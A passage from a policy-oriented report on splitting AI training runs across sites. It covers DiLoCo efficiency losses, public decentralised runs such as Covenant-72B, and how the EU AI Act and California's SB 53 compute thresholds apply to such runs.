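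AdamW actually bases its estimate on many past steps, which reduces the error. Adding replicas increases it, because each replica gets a smaller share of the batch and so a noisier gradient. With plain SGD, the order makes no difference for a single step, but *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) derives that over several steps, several workers produce more noise than one at the same total batch size.

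Belilovsky and colleagues found that the choice of inner optimiser greatly affects the penalty. With 512 million parameters and 96 replicas, AdamW ended 12% above its own result with data parallelism, even though the team had made it average over more past steps to suit the smaller batches. SPlus, a newer optimiser, ended only 2% above. SPlus also keeps only signs, but it first combines the numbers so that their errors are largely independent, and averaging then reduces the noise about equally in every direction.

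Studies disagree on whether the damage lasts. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) switched a small model from DiLoCo to data parallelism and found that it did not catch up. The gap grew when they fine-tuned it on example conversations. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a Google paper that used larger models, reports no harm to later training.

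### From eight replicas to ten thousand

Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), reads the results of Charles and colleagues to mean that going from one replica to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. That is about the middle of the range in the table above. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then 10,000 replicas, which is 8 multiplied by itself 4.43 times, cost a factor of

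1.5^(log₈ 10,000) = 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6.

Epoch AI calls this calculation naive. The data cover only one of the 4.43 eightfold steps, and there is no reason to expect the same efficiency loss at the others. Small differences in the factor for eight replicas also grow when the calculation is extended to 10,000. Charles and colleagues fitted a single curve to all their model sizes and numbers of replicas, and converting it to compute in the same way gives a factor of 1.6 for eight replicas and almost 9 for 10,000.

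*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* has since covered part of the gap, reporting runs with up to 128 replicas at equal compute. The table compares its results for standard DiLoCo with Epoch AI's rule, converting losses to compute as before. The conversion is only a rough guide here because the runs used a different collection of text.

| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | 178 million parameters | 512 million parameters |
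|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | +2.4% loss, 1.6 times the compute | +1.6% loss, 1.4 times the compute |
| 64 | 2.3 times | +10.9% loss, 9 times | +8.7% loss, 6 times |
| 128 | 2.6 times | +16.5% loss, 25 times | not tested |

The rule works for eight replicas and fails badly beyond that. But these runs are an unfavourable case for splitting because the models were small. The smaller one had a total batch of 524,000 tokens, so each of 128 replicas received about 4,100 tokens per step, or two passages of text. A large run has a far bigger batch to divide. Better methods also recover much of the loss. With 64 replicas of the larger model, IsoLoCo, the variant proposed in the same paper, reduced the penalty from 8.7% to 3.2% by evening out the strength of the averaged update across directions.

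The optimiser SPlus does about as well. With 96 replicas, its loss was 3.9% higher than that of the best data-parallel run Belilovsky and colleagues trained with any optimiser. That gap is equivalent to a factor of about 2.2 in compute, close to the 2.4 that Epoch AI's rule gives. So the rule may be reasonable for the best current methods and much too optimistic for standard DiLoCo on small models. None of these studies tested more than 128 replicas. With 10,000, even the 15-million-token batch in the earlier worked example would give each replica only 1,500 tokens, which is shorter than a single passage used in these experiments.

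The number of replicas matters more than how often they communicate. In the merging experiments, going from 8 replicas to 64 increased the small model's loss by 8%, while lengthening the interval between communications by the same factor, from 30 steps to 240, increased it by 2%.

### The memory limit

If every site must hold a full replica of the model, the site with the least memory limits the model's size. Adding sites adds compute, but the developer can use it only to train the same model on more text.

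At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for 10^25 FLOP has √(10^25 / 120), or about 290 billion, parameters and trains on 5.8 trillion tokens. If the sites can hold only 29 billion parameters, the same compute trains the smaller model on 58 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter, which is 100 times the best ratio. In general, a model that is k times too small gets k² times too many tokens per parameter. This is called overtraining, and each additional token improves the model less.

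Rahman built a simulator to estimate how efficient split runs are. The figures below show how much of a run's compute it estimates is still useful, meaning the compute that a model of the best size would need to reach the same loss.

| Tokens per parameter, relative to the best ratio | Share of compute still useful |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 96% |
| 7 times | 63% |
| 21 times | 37% |
| 51 times | 21% |

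The estimates are based on scaling laws that other researchers fitted to much smaller runs, and Rahman notes that the estimates could be wrong in either direction. They also assume an unlimited supply of fresh text. Rahman says no one has yet collected tens of trillions of different tokens from the open web, so the developer in the example would have to repeat some of the text, which would help even less.

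Developers who expect many users may overtrain on purpose, accepting a higher training bill for a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The model in the earlier worked example, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, has 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the best ratio. Only the overtraining that a developer would have avoided at a single site counts as efficiency lost to splitting. Overtraining does not seem to worsen the replica penalty. Charles and colleagues trained with up to 16 times the best ratio and up to four replicas, and the methods' relative performance stayed about the same.

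A developer can get around the limit with pipeline parallelism, which spreads one replica across a group of sites. The model can then be larger, and there are fewer replicas to average, but activations must be compressed enough for a slow connection, which loses some efficiency at each boundary between sites. Under Rahman's more cautious assumptions, dividing the model into eight stages wastes 44% of the compute. The best-guess assumptions imply a smaller loss, but few experiments exist to show which set is more accurate.

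### A few campuses or thousands of small sites

A company that splits a run between two or four large campuses avoids nearly all of these losses. Each campus can hold the whole model and gets a large share of the batch. Measured results range from a slight gain to a loss of about 6% of the compute. If the connection is fast enough, the campuses can use ordinary data parallelism and lose no learning.

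Eight replicas also did well in Google's later work. Besides the ordinary models described earlier, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a mixture-of-experts model that averaged 67.9 on language tests, against 68.4 with data parallelism, and 55.1 on tests with images, against 54.9. These scores are less sensitive than loss, so a penalty of a percent or so could go unnoticed. The largest of Google's comparisons, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, took only 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a three-hundredth of the EU's threshold. If the penalty keeps shrinking with size, or at least does not grow, a frontier run split between a few campuses loses very little efficiency.

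With thousands of small sites, the losses from the replica penalty and overtraining multiply. In one of Rahman's scenarios, with a few dozen small sites, splitting the run leaves 37% of the compute effective and overtraining leaves 63% of that, so the model is only as good as one trained efficiently with 23% of the operations. In a scenario with thousands of sites, splitting leaves 39% and overtraining leaves 21% of that, or 8% overall. Averaging many replicas usually causes the largest loss from splitting, while long intervals between synchronizations lose 2 to 10% and compressing the updates loses about 1%.

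The simulator's main factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas, so the 8% estimate could easily be 3% or 20%. Evidence from a real run is more encouraging. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1, which was trained over the internet, is about as capable as a small Qwen programming model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute. But the comparison is loose because the two models are quite different, and INTELLECT-1 used far less compute than a frontier model.

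### Why reinforcement learning is easier to split

After pre-training, the long first stage on ordinary text, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The chips spend most of their time producing attempts, and this work is easy to spread over many sites because no attempt depends on another.

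A site that produces attempts needs a copy of the model but no gradients or running averages, so it needs less memory. It sends back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is a few tens of kilobytes, while one gradient for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes. The developer must also send new parameters to the sites, but they don't have to arrive immediately. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the sites keep working during transfers, using a version of the model that is often two to five updates old.

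One well-connected site can make all the updates to the parameters, so this stage avoids averaging many replicas. In INTELLECT-2, a run of this kind, the scattered machines that produced attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that did the training, according to Epoch AI. This stage still has to start from a capable model that has already been pre-trained.

### What a threshold counts

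A training compute threshold counts operations, regardless of how much the model learns from them. A split run therefore reaches the threshold with a weaker model than a centralised run would. The next table applies the estimates above to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Run | Centralised compute that would give an equal model when the run reaches 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed to equal a centralised run of 10^25 FLOP |
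|---|---|---|
| Four campuses (6% penalty) | 9.4 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| Eight replicas (factor 1.5) | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| A few dozen small sites (Rahman) | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 replicas (factor 6, no memory limit) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Thousands of small sites (Rahman) | 8 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

In the last case, the developer would pass both the EU's and California's thresholds to get a model that a single data centre could have trained with 10^25 FLOP. If the law adds up all the parts, splitting a run leaves a developer worse off. A regulator could in theory discount the inefficient operations, but for 96 replicas of the same small model the right discount ranges from a factor of 1.5 to 10, depending on the optimiser. An outsider who estimates the total from the number of chips and the running time also needs to allow for idle chips, or the estimate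 will be too high.

If the law counts each part separately, lost efficiency increases the number of parts a developer needs. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the earlier figures of 10, 100 and 1,000 parts under the thresholds of California, the EU and the treaty proposal assume that splitting loses no efficiency. Under Epoch AI's rule, with one replica per part, a developer would need about 18, 300 and 5,300 parts to train an equally good model.

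## Who has trained across several sites, and at what scale?

A few large companies split training runs across their own linked data centres, while start-ups, researchers and volunteers pool smaller amounts of hardware over the public internet. The largest public run with a known token count used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

### What the large companies have disclosed

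Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, but it is unclear how many there were or how far apart. Kryś and colleagues say the same of Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but give no distances, which neither company has made public. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 by dividing each batch among several buildings near one another, which is ordinary data parallelism over short links. Epoch AI also writes that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses.

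"Several data centres" could mean neighbouring buildings joined by fast links or two campuses in different states. This matters for cluster-based thresholds because a regulator could reasonably treat the buildings as one cluster, but hardly the campuses.

Later disclosures give more detail about distance, but they cover tests and equipment, not leading models. In May 2025, Nvidia tested data parallelism on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. It has also extended its communication library, the software through which chips exchange data. Nvidia's *NCCL Deep Dive* describes how this lets jobs run across several data centres with few changes to the training program. Google DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter run across four regions of the United States remains the clearest case of a company disclosing both a model and how its training was spread across sites.

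Companies are also building the networks that larger split runs would need. In 2026 Google introduced Virgo, a network design that it intends to use to run a whole campus as one system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Microsoft wants to train models across distant regions of its cloud. Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Such cables can also carry other traffic, so the sum is not a measure of how much training Microsoft plans to split.

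### A ten-gigawatt run on paper

In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI worked out whether a company could split a training run far larger than any so far. It assumed the run would need 10 gigawatts of power, about what forecasters expect the largest training clusters to need by 2030. It picked 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Each station would have a data centre nearby, and 4,800 km of new fibre would connect the data centres.

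The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP a second. At 30% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would perform

2 × 10^22 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP,

a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI imagined a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and 2,000 trillion tokens of text.

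The plan doesn't use DiLoCo. The sites exchange full gradients at every step, so everything depends on how long a step takes:

1. Epoch AI estimated that batches could contain up to 1.1 billion tokens before larger ones stop being useful. The run then has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
2. It allowed each exchange 5% of that time, or about 0.25 seconds. Even if the chips stood idle during every exchange, the run would last only five days longer.
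3. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre.
4. A gradient with 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits takes up 1.15 × 10^15 bits. At 6 petabits per second, sending it takes 0.19 seconds, which brings the whole exchange to about 0.22 seconds.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. On land, that capacity is cheap relative to the data centres and servers. Epoch AI estimated $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers.

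The weakest assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the useful limit were 110 million instead of 1.1 billion, each step would last about half a second and leave 24 milliseconds for the exchange. The signal needs that long just to travel between sites, however much fibre the company lays. The company would have to accept a slower run, send data during training, or exchange less often.

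Epoch AI concludes that the plan is feasible but doesn't expect companies to prefer it. Long links fail, engineers have more to coordinate, and fibre across several states needs many permits. A single campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need constant communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites while they can get enough power, and to combine sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each once they want more than 10 gigawatts in total.

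Splitting a run this way would not bring it under today's thresholds, even if a regulator counted each site separately. The smallest site in the plan has 300 megawatts, or 3% of the total power. Its share of the run would be 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times California's threshold and more than the estimated training compute of any existing model.

### Has a frontier run crossed a border?

None of the companies has disclosed doing any part of a frontier run in a second country. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since they don't disclose most locations.

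Technical limits explain little of why companies keep training runs within one country. Crossing an ocean adds a few tens of milliseconds to an exchange, which a run with steps of several seconds can tolerate. Capacity is a bigger problem for a run on the scale of Epoch AI's plan, but low-communication training would solve it. If the sites exchanged results every 24 steps and used 4-bit numbers, they would need 96 times less capacity, or about 60 terabits per second, which is less than a third of the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. A land border, such as the one between the United States and Canada, is no harder to cross with fibre than a state border. Companies probably stay in one country because of permits, contracts and the locations of their existing data centres, and those reasons could change quickly.

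### Training over the public internet

Public training runs have crossed borders from the start. Their organisers publish far more than the large companies do, usually including the finished model, so outsiders can test it.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) gave the same tests to three models trained over the internet and several trained in ordinary data centres. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the sensible continuation of a short text, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. All three are multiple choice with about four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The compute figures in the table are 6 × parameters × tokens.

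| Model | Trained | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | Over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | 44.8% | 70.3% | 32.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | In data centres | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.1% | 76.2% | 41.7% |
| Consilience, 40 billion | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 31.1% | 63.7% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 56.8% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
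| LLM360 K2, 65 billion | In data centres | 5.5 × 10^23 | 53.8% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In data centres | 8.4 × 10^23 | 57.4% | 84.3% | 65.6% |

Prime Intellect trained **INTELLECT-1** in late 2024 on a trillion tokens. The company had already published an open version of DiLoCo and used it to train a model with a billion parameters. It presented the new run as a tenfold step towards open models that anyone could help train, but it approved every participant in this one. Up to 14 participants took part at once, on different continents, each with eight H100s. They exchanged results every 100 steps, using 8-bit numbers. Each round had about 38 minutes of training and 8 minutes of communication, so the chips spent 82% of the time computing.

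INTELLECT-1 nearly matched LLaMA-2-7B on the science questions but fell well behind on MMLU. LLaMA-2-7B was trained with 40% more compute and on different text, so the gap does not measure how much splitting the run hurt performance.

Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning in 2025 for **INTELLECT-2**. It further trained QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using attempts at problems from more than 800 machines. Kryś and colleagues point to later tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than QwQ-32B. They don't know whether the decentralised procedure was the cause, since the same tests also raised doubts about other groups' reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

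For the purpose of applying a compute threshold, INTELLECT-2 belongs with training runs carried out one after another, because Alibaba almost certainly did most of the computing behind the final model before the first participant joined.

**Consilience 40B.** Nous Research, another start-up, used the compression method DeMo to train Consilience on its Psyche network with approved participants. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had seen 1.2 trillion tokens. It had used about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, yet scored lower on all three tests in the table and no better than guessing on MMLU. This may be partly because the run was still under way, and models often improve noticeably in the last phase of training. Its training text also included much code and many languages, which these English tests don't cover. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a public run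 by its parameters or FLOP.

The size of the Consilience run is also uncertain. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs, including Consilience, used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Only Consilience could plausibly have reached the upper figure, but it would have had to train on 2.5 trillion tokens to do so.

Pluralis Research has trained models by dividing their layers among participants. The first large model it trained this way had 8 billion parameters. In a later open run, it trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world, some with connections of only 80 megabits per second.

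Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that at 100 megabits per second, passing the uncompressed activations for one 4,000-token text from one stage of the model to the next takes about 5 seconds, and passing them through the whole model takes nearly 3 minutes. Training requires hundreds of thousands of such passes. Pluralis compressed the activations about a hundredfold, which cut the time between stages to 0.05 seconds. The cards also differed about fivefold in speed, and participants left without notice. Sometimes exchanges failed and a computer could average with only a tenth of its partners, so Pluralis let training continue with copies that had become slightly different.

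The run had no central server to decide when computers should average their results. However, Pluralis used a program called an authoriser to admit each computer, and other machines directed the text through the stages.

In June 2026 Pluralis trained another model with 8 billion parameters, this time on thousands of chips that ranged from gaming cards to high-end machines, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of such training. Having more participants does not mean the run used more compute. A model of this size would have to train on 10 trillion tokens to match the compute of Covenant-72B.

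**Covenant-72B.** This is the strongest public model of the group. Covenant AI, a company that works on the Bittensor blockchain, trained 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips, could join without approval and earn rewards. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but each round used updates from at most 20 of them, and from 17 on average. A validator program tested updates on small samples of text and chose the best. It also checked whether each update improved the model more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, which exposed participants who copied someone else's work.

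On average, 24 participants sent updates in each round, and the validator rejected almost a third of those updates. If the 1.1 trillion tokens include only accepted work, the participants performed roughly 40% more operations than the formula gives. Erben and colleagues' counting rule would exclude the rejected work because it did not change the final parameters.

Each round had 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, followed by 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues achieved this with SparseLoCo, which sent one number in 64 and compressed the updates by a factor of 146. They state that no participant received data faster than 500 megabits per second. That is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds, because fetching 19 compressed updates of about 2 gigabytes each would take ten minutes at that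 speed. The figures would roughly fit if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips.

Covenant-72B is close in quality to LLM360 K2, which used slightly more training compute, and to LLaMA-2-70B, which used nearly twice as much. It scored higher than both on MMLU and lower than both on HellaSwag. After further training for conversation, it scored higher than K2's chat version on competition mathematics (26% against 19%) but lower on school mathematics (64% against 79%). These are good results for a run over the internet. They don't prove that splitting the run didn't reduce quality, because Covenant AI had access to better training text than Meta did when it made LLaMA 2 in 2023. Both comparison models are also old and well behind the leading models of 2026.

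Participation was open, but Covenant AI still coordinated the run. It chose the model, the text and the schedule, and changed the settings as the run went on. When fewer participants joined than expected, it kept the size of the training steps constant for a while so that the run could last longer. When progress stalled near the end, it made the outer steps smaller.

### Claims of something larger

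In the same month that Covenant AI published its report, its competitor 0G Labs (2026) disputed its record, stating that it had trained a model of 107 billion parameters with China Mobile in July 2025, using the DiLoCoX method. Its press release compares the models only by parameter count, but a developer can demonstrate a training method on a large model with relatively few steps. The 0G Labs model would have needed about 740 billion tokens of training to equal Covenant-72B in compute. 0G Labs also announced that it had begun retraining the model in public and promised to release the finished parameters, intermediate versions and test results, which would settle the dispute.

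Larger runs may come from public supercomputers. *LLMs pretraining* (Mom, 2025) describes Boom, a project to train across national computing centres, first with a small model to show that it works and later with a big one. Mom works at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and researchers elsewhere also take part. *BOOM* (Ciccone, 2025) lists seven machines in seven European countries, with about 71,000 AI chips in total. The team plans to train a multilingual model with 14 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, which would take 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice the compute of Covenant-72B.

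So far the team has reported only a first stage, in one country. It trained a model on 2.5 trillion tokens in 21 days, using 400 chips of the Spanish supercomputer MareNostrum 5, less than a tenth of the machine. This took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, over 40% of the compute used for Covenant-72B. The team then used an intermediate version of the model to test DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges. At the end of 2025, the team had yet to train across several countries.

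The obstacles are mostly administrative. Many of these machines have no internet connection for security reasons, users must queue, and jobs can run for only one to three days. Ciccone's solution to the missing connections is to negotiate with the people who run the centres. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, has also granted computing time for two similar plans. *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* describes a model with 27 billion parameters, and *Joint Proof of Concept* describes one with 32 billion. Both are project descriptions from 2025, and neither reports a finished model.

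### The runs beside the thresholds

The EU also treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties than its 10^25 FLOP threshold does.

| Run or threshold | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 participants at once |
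| Pluralis's open runs (2025 and 2026) | 7.5 and 8 billion | – | Probably well below Covenant-72B | Over 1,700 graphics cards, then thousands of chips |
| EU indicator for general-purpose models | | | 10^23 | |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 participants, up to 20 at once |
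| Boom (planned) | 14 billion | 11 trillion | 9.2 × 10^23 | At least three European institutions |
| Threshold in one treaty proposal | | | 10^24 | |
| EU threshold | | | 10^25 | |
| California's threshold | | | 10^26 | |
| Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt run (hypothetical) | 72 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 5 × 10^28 | One company, 23 sites |

The table omits INTELLECT-2 because its compute depends on whether one counts Alibaba's base model. Covenant-72B's compute is almost five times the EU's indicator, about half the treaty proposal's threshold and about a twentieth of 10^25. No public run in the table would trigger the EU's or California's main threshold, even with all its parts added together.

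### How fast could public runs grow?

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years, in 2031.

Epoch AI thinks the technology would allow a larger run. INTELLECT-1 used only two methods to reduce data transfer, and Epoch AI estimated that stronger compression would have permitted a model eight times as large, which would take 64 times the compute at a fixed ratio of text to parameters. Epoch AI is less sure that such a run could get enough chips. The world had AI hardware equal to 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre held about 300,000, so there is plenty of computing outside the biggest sites, but most of it belongs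 to owners who have their own uses for it. Epoch AI looked at two existing networks to judge how much computing a public project might attract.

Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, comparable to the run that produced GPT-4. This calculation assumes every chip works at full speed all the time. At 40% utilisation, the total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Kryś and colleagues also caution that training a model is very different from simulating proteins, so the speeds are not directly comparable.

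The other example is Bitcoin, whose computers and buildings have cost some $30 billion. The same money would buy about a gigawatt of AI capacity, enough for 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's machines are no use for training models, so the comparison only shows how much investment a decentralised network can attract when it pays its participants. Decentralised AI projects have attracted far less. Six of the best-known start-ups had raised about $145 million between them by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues.

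From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that public runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 size, and that the fast growth could last another three to six years. These estimates don't fit together well, because at 20 times a year, 50-fold growth takes 1.3 years and 5,000-fold growth takes 2.8. Growth would have to slow down to last three years or more. Epoch AI does not expect public runs to reach the frontier this decade. The large companies have no reason to join, because their own data centres are more efficient, and a public network would need extra compute to make up for what it loses by splitting the run.

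### What has happened since

The runs of 2026 suggest that 20-fold annual growth in compute is too high an estimate. Compute grew eightfold in the 15 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year. Growth of 20 times a year would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by March 2026, five times the compute of Covenant-72B. Two runs are a poor basis for a trend, and a single large project could return growth to the earlier rate, but no known run since March has done so.

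The compute gap between decentralized training runs and frontier runs has not narrowed. Epoch AI estimated it at about 1,000 times in December 2025. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute, nearly 10^27 FLOP, is about 2,000 times that of Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI may also have overestimated the speed of the largest network, Templar, on which Covenant AI trained its model. It estimated that Templar ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. In the settings that Lidin and colleagues published, 17 participants processed about 200 million tokens in a 21-minute round. For a model with 72 billion parameters, those settings imply a speed of 7 × 10^16 FLOP a second, more than 4,000 times slower than a frontier data centre. At this speed the run would take 80 days.

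This makes Epoch AI's main conclusion, that public runs will not reach the frontier this decade, look more likely to hold. Reaching a fixed threshold is much easier than reaching the frontier. Starting from Covenant-72B's compute, a public run would reach 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 if compute grew 20-fold a year, and in early 2028 if it grew 5-fold a year. It would reach California's threshold in early 2028 at the faster rate, or mid-2029 at the slower one.

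The hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP already exists many times over. To finish such a run in 80 days at the same efficiency, Covenant AI would need about 350 participants at once instead of 17, each with eight B200s, for a total of 2,800 chips. It is uncertain whether 350 replicas would still learn well, because none of the DiLoCo studies discussed earlier used more than 128. Each participant would perform only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is half the compute used for INTELLECT-1 and less than a third of the EU's lowest compute threshold.

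## Do today's AI laws count a split run as one?

When one developer trains a model at several sites at once, the laws of the EU and California almost certainly count the run as one. Their thresholds apply to the compute used to train a model and set no condition on where the chips are. The laws are much less clear when several developers train a model one after another or pool their chips. The total compute can then pass a threshold without any developer clearly having to report it.

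None of these laws mentions DiLoCo or training across sites, so applying them to a split run means interpreting their general wording. The table lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It also includes two former US federal measures, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and a reporting rule that the Department of Commerce proposed in 2024.

| Measure | Threshold | Applies to | Status in October 2026 |
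|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All training of one model | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | One model, and the compute its developer used | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much the same as in California | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^20 per second | One model, or the machines in one data centre | Revoked in January 2025 |
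| Proposed rule of 2024 | 10^26 operations, or 10^20 per second | One training run, or the machines on one fast network | Never took effect |

### What counts towards the EU's threshold

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

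The word "cumulative" matters most for a split run. Under Recital 111, in the act's preamble, the total includes the computation used to improve the model before its release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail and include an annex on estimating training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

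As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to changing its parameters (also called weights). Under the annex, if a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, the compute that went into those weights counts towards the new model's total.

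DiLoCo appears to fall under both rules. Its outer step uses every site's pseudo-gradient to change the shared parameters, so the work at every site contributes directly to the update. In the simplest version, the sites average their weights. If a developer trains a model at four sites that each perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP, each site is well below the threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission.

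The rule on combined weights may be meant for finished models, and so not for DiLoCo, which averages unfinished copies of a single model. Even then, the general rule would still cover the work at all four sites. It also covers pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds only some of the layers, because updating the parameters requires the calculations at every stage.

The arithmetic works for any number of sites. Under the annex, a provider using the hardware formula averages the peak speeds if the chips differ. If the number of chips changes during training, it calculates each period separately and adds the results. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doesn't reduce the total. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a provider could acceptably report 8 × 10^24 FLOP after using as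 much as 1.04 × 10^25.

Providers have to make their first estimate before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must track the compute they are using and expect to use. This is harder in a run that anyone can join, such as Covenant-72B, which might pass 10^25 FLOP if it attracts more participants than planned. The two weeks start when the organiser knows that the run will pass the threshold.

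If a run over thousands of small sites is so inefficient that it passes 10^25 FLOP but produces a weak model, the provider can contest the presumption by sending the Commission test results or forecasts showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the evidence and end if it agrees.

### What the EU leaves out

Developers can also combine the results of several training runs without combining weights. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, called the parent. The European Commission does not require the new model's provider to count the compute that trained the parent. It does count the operations the parent performs to generate training text, unless that text is publicly accessible. This includes text the developer discards, so if the parent generates 100 answers and the developer trains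 on the best ten, the operations behind all 100 count.

Generating text takes far less compute than training the model that generates it. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 2 × 7 × 10^10 operations per token, so generating a trillion tokens takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose ten sites each train a model of this size with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer averages their weights, it must count all 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If it instead uses the ten models to generate a trillion tokens and trains a new model on them with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it counts only the generation and the new training, about 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

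The two methods are not interchangeable, because averaging models trained separately from random starting points generally doesn't work, and a student may be weaker than its teachers. Still, the two totals differ greatly. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, which Harned wrote for the law firm Fenwick, describes a company that trains a large teacher, never offers it in the EU, and sells only a student trained below 10^25 FLOP. Harned adds that the plan might fail, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. Systemic risk is the act's term for risks specific to the most capable models.

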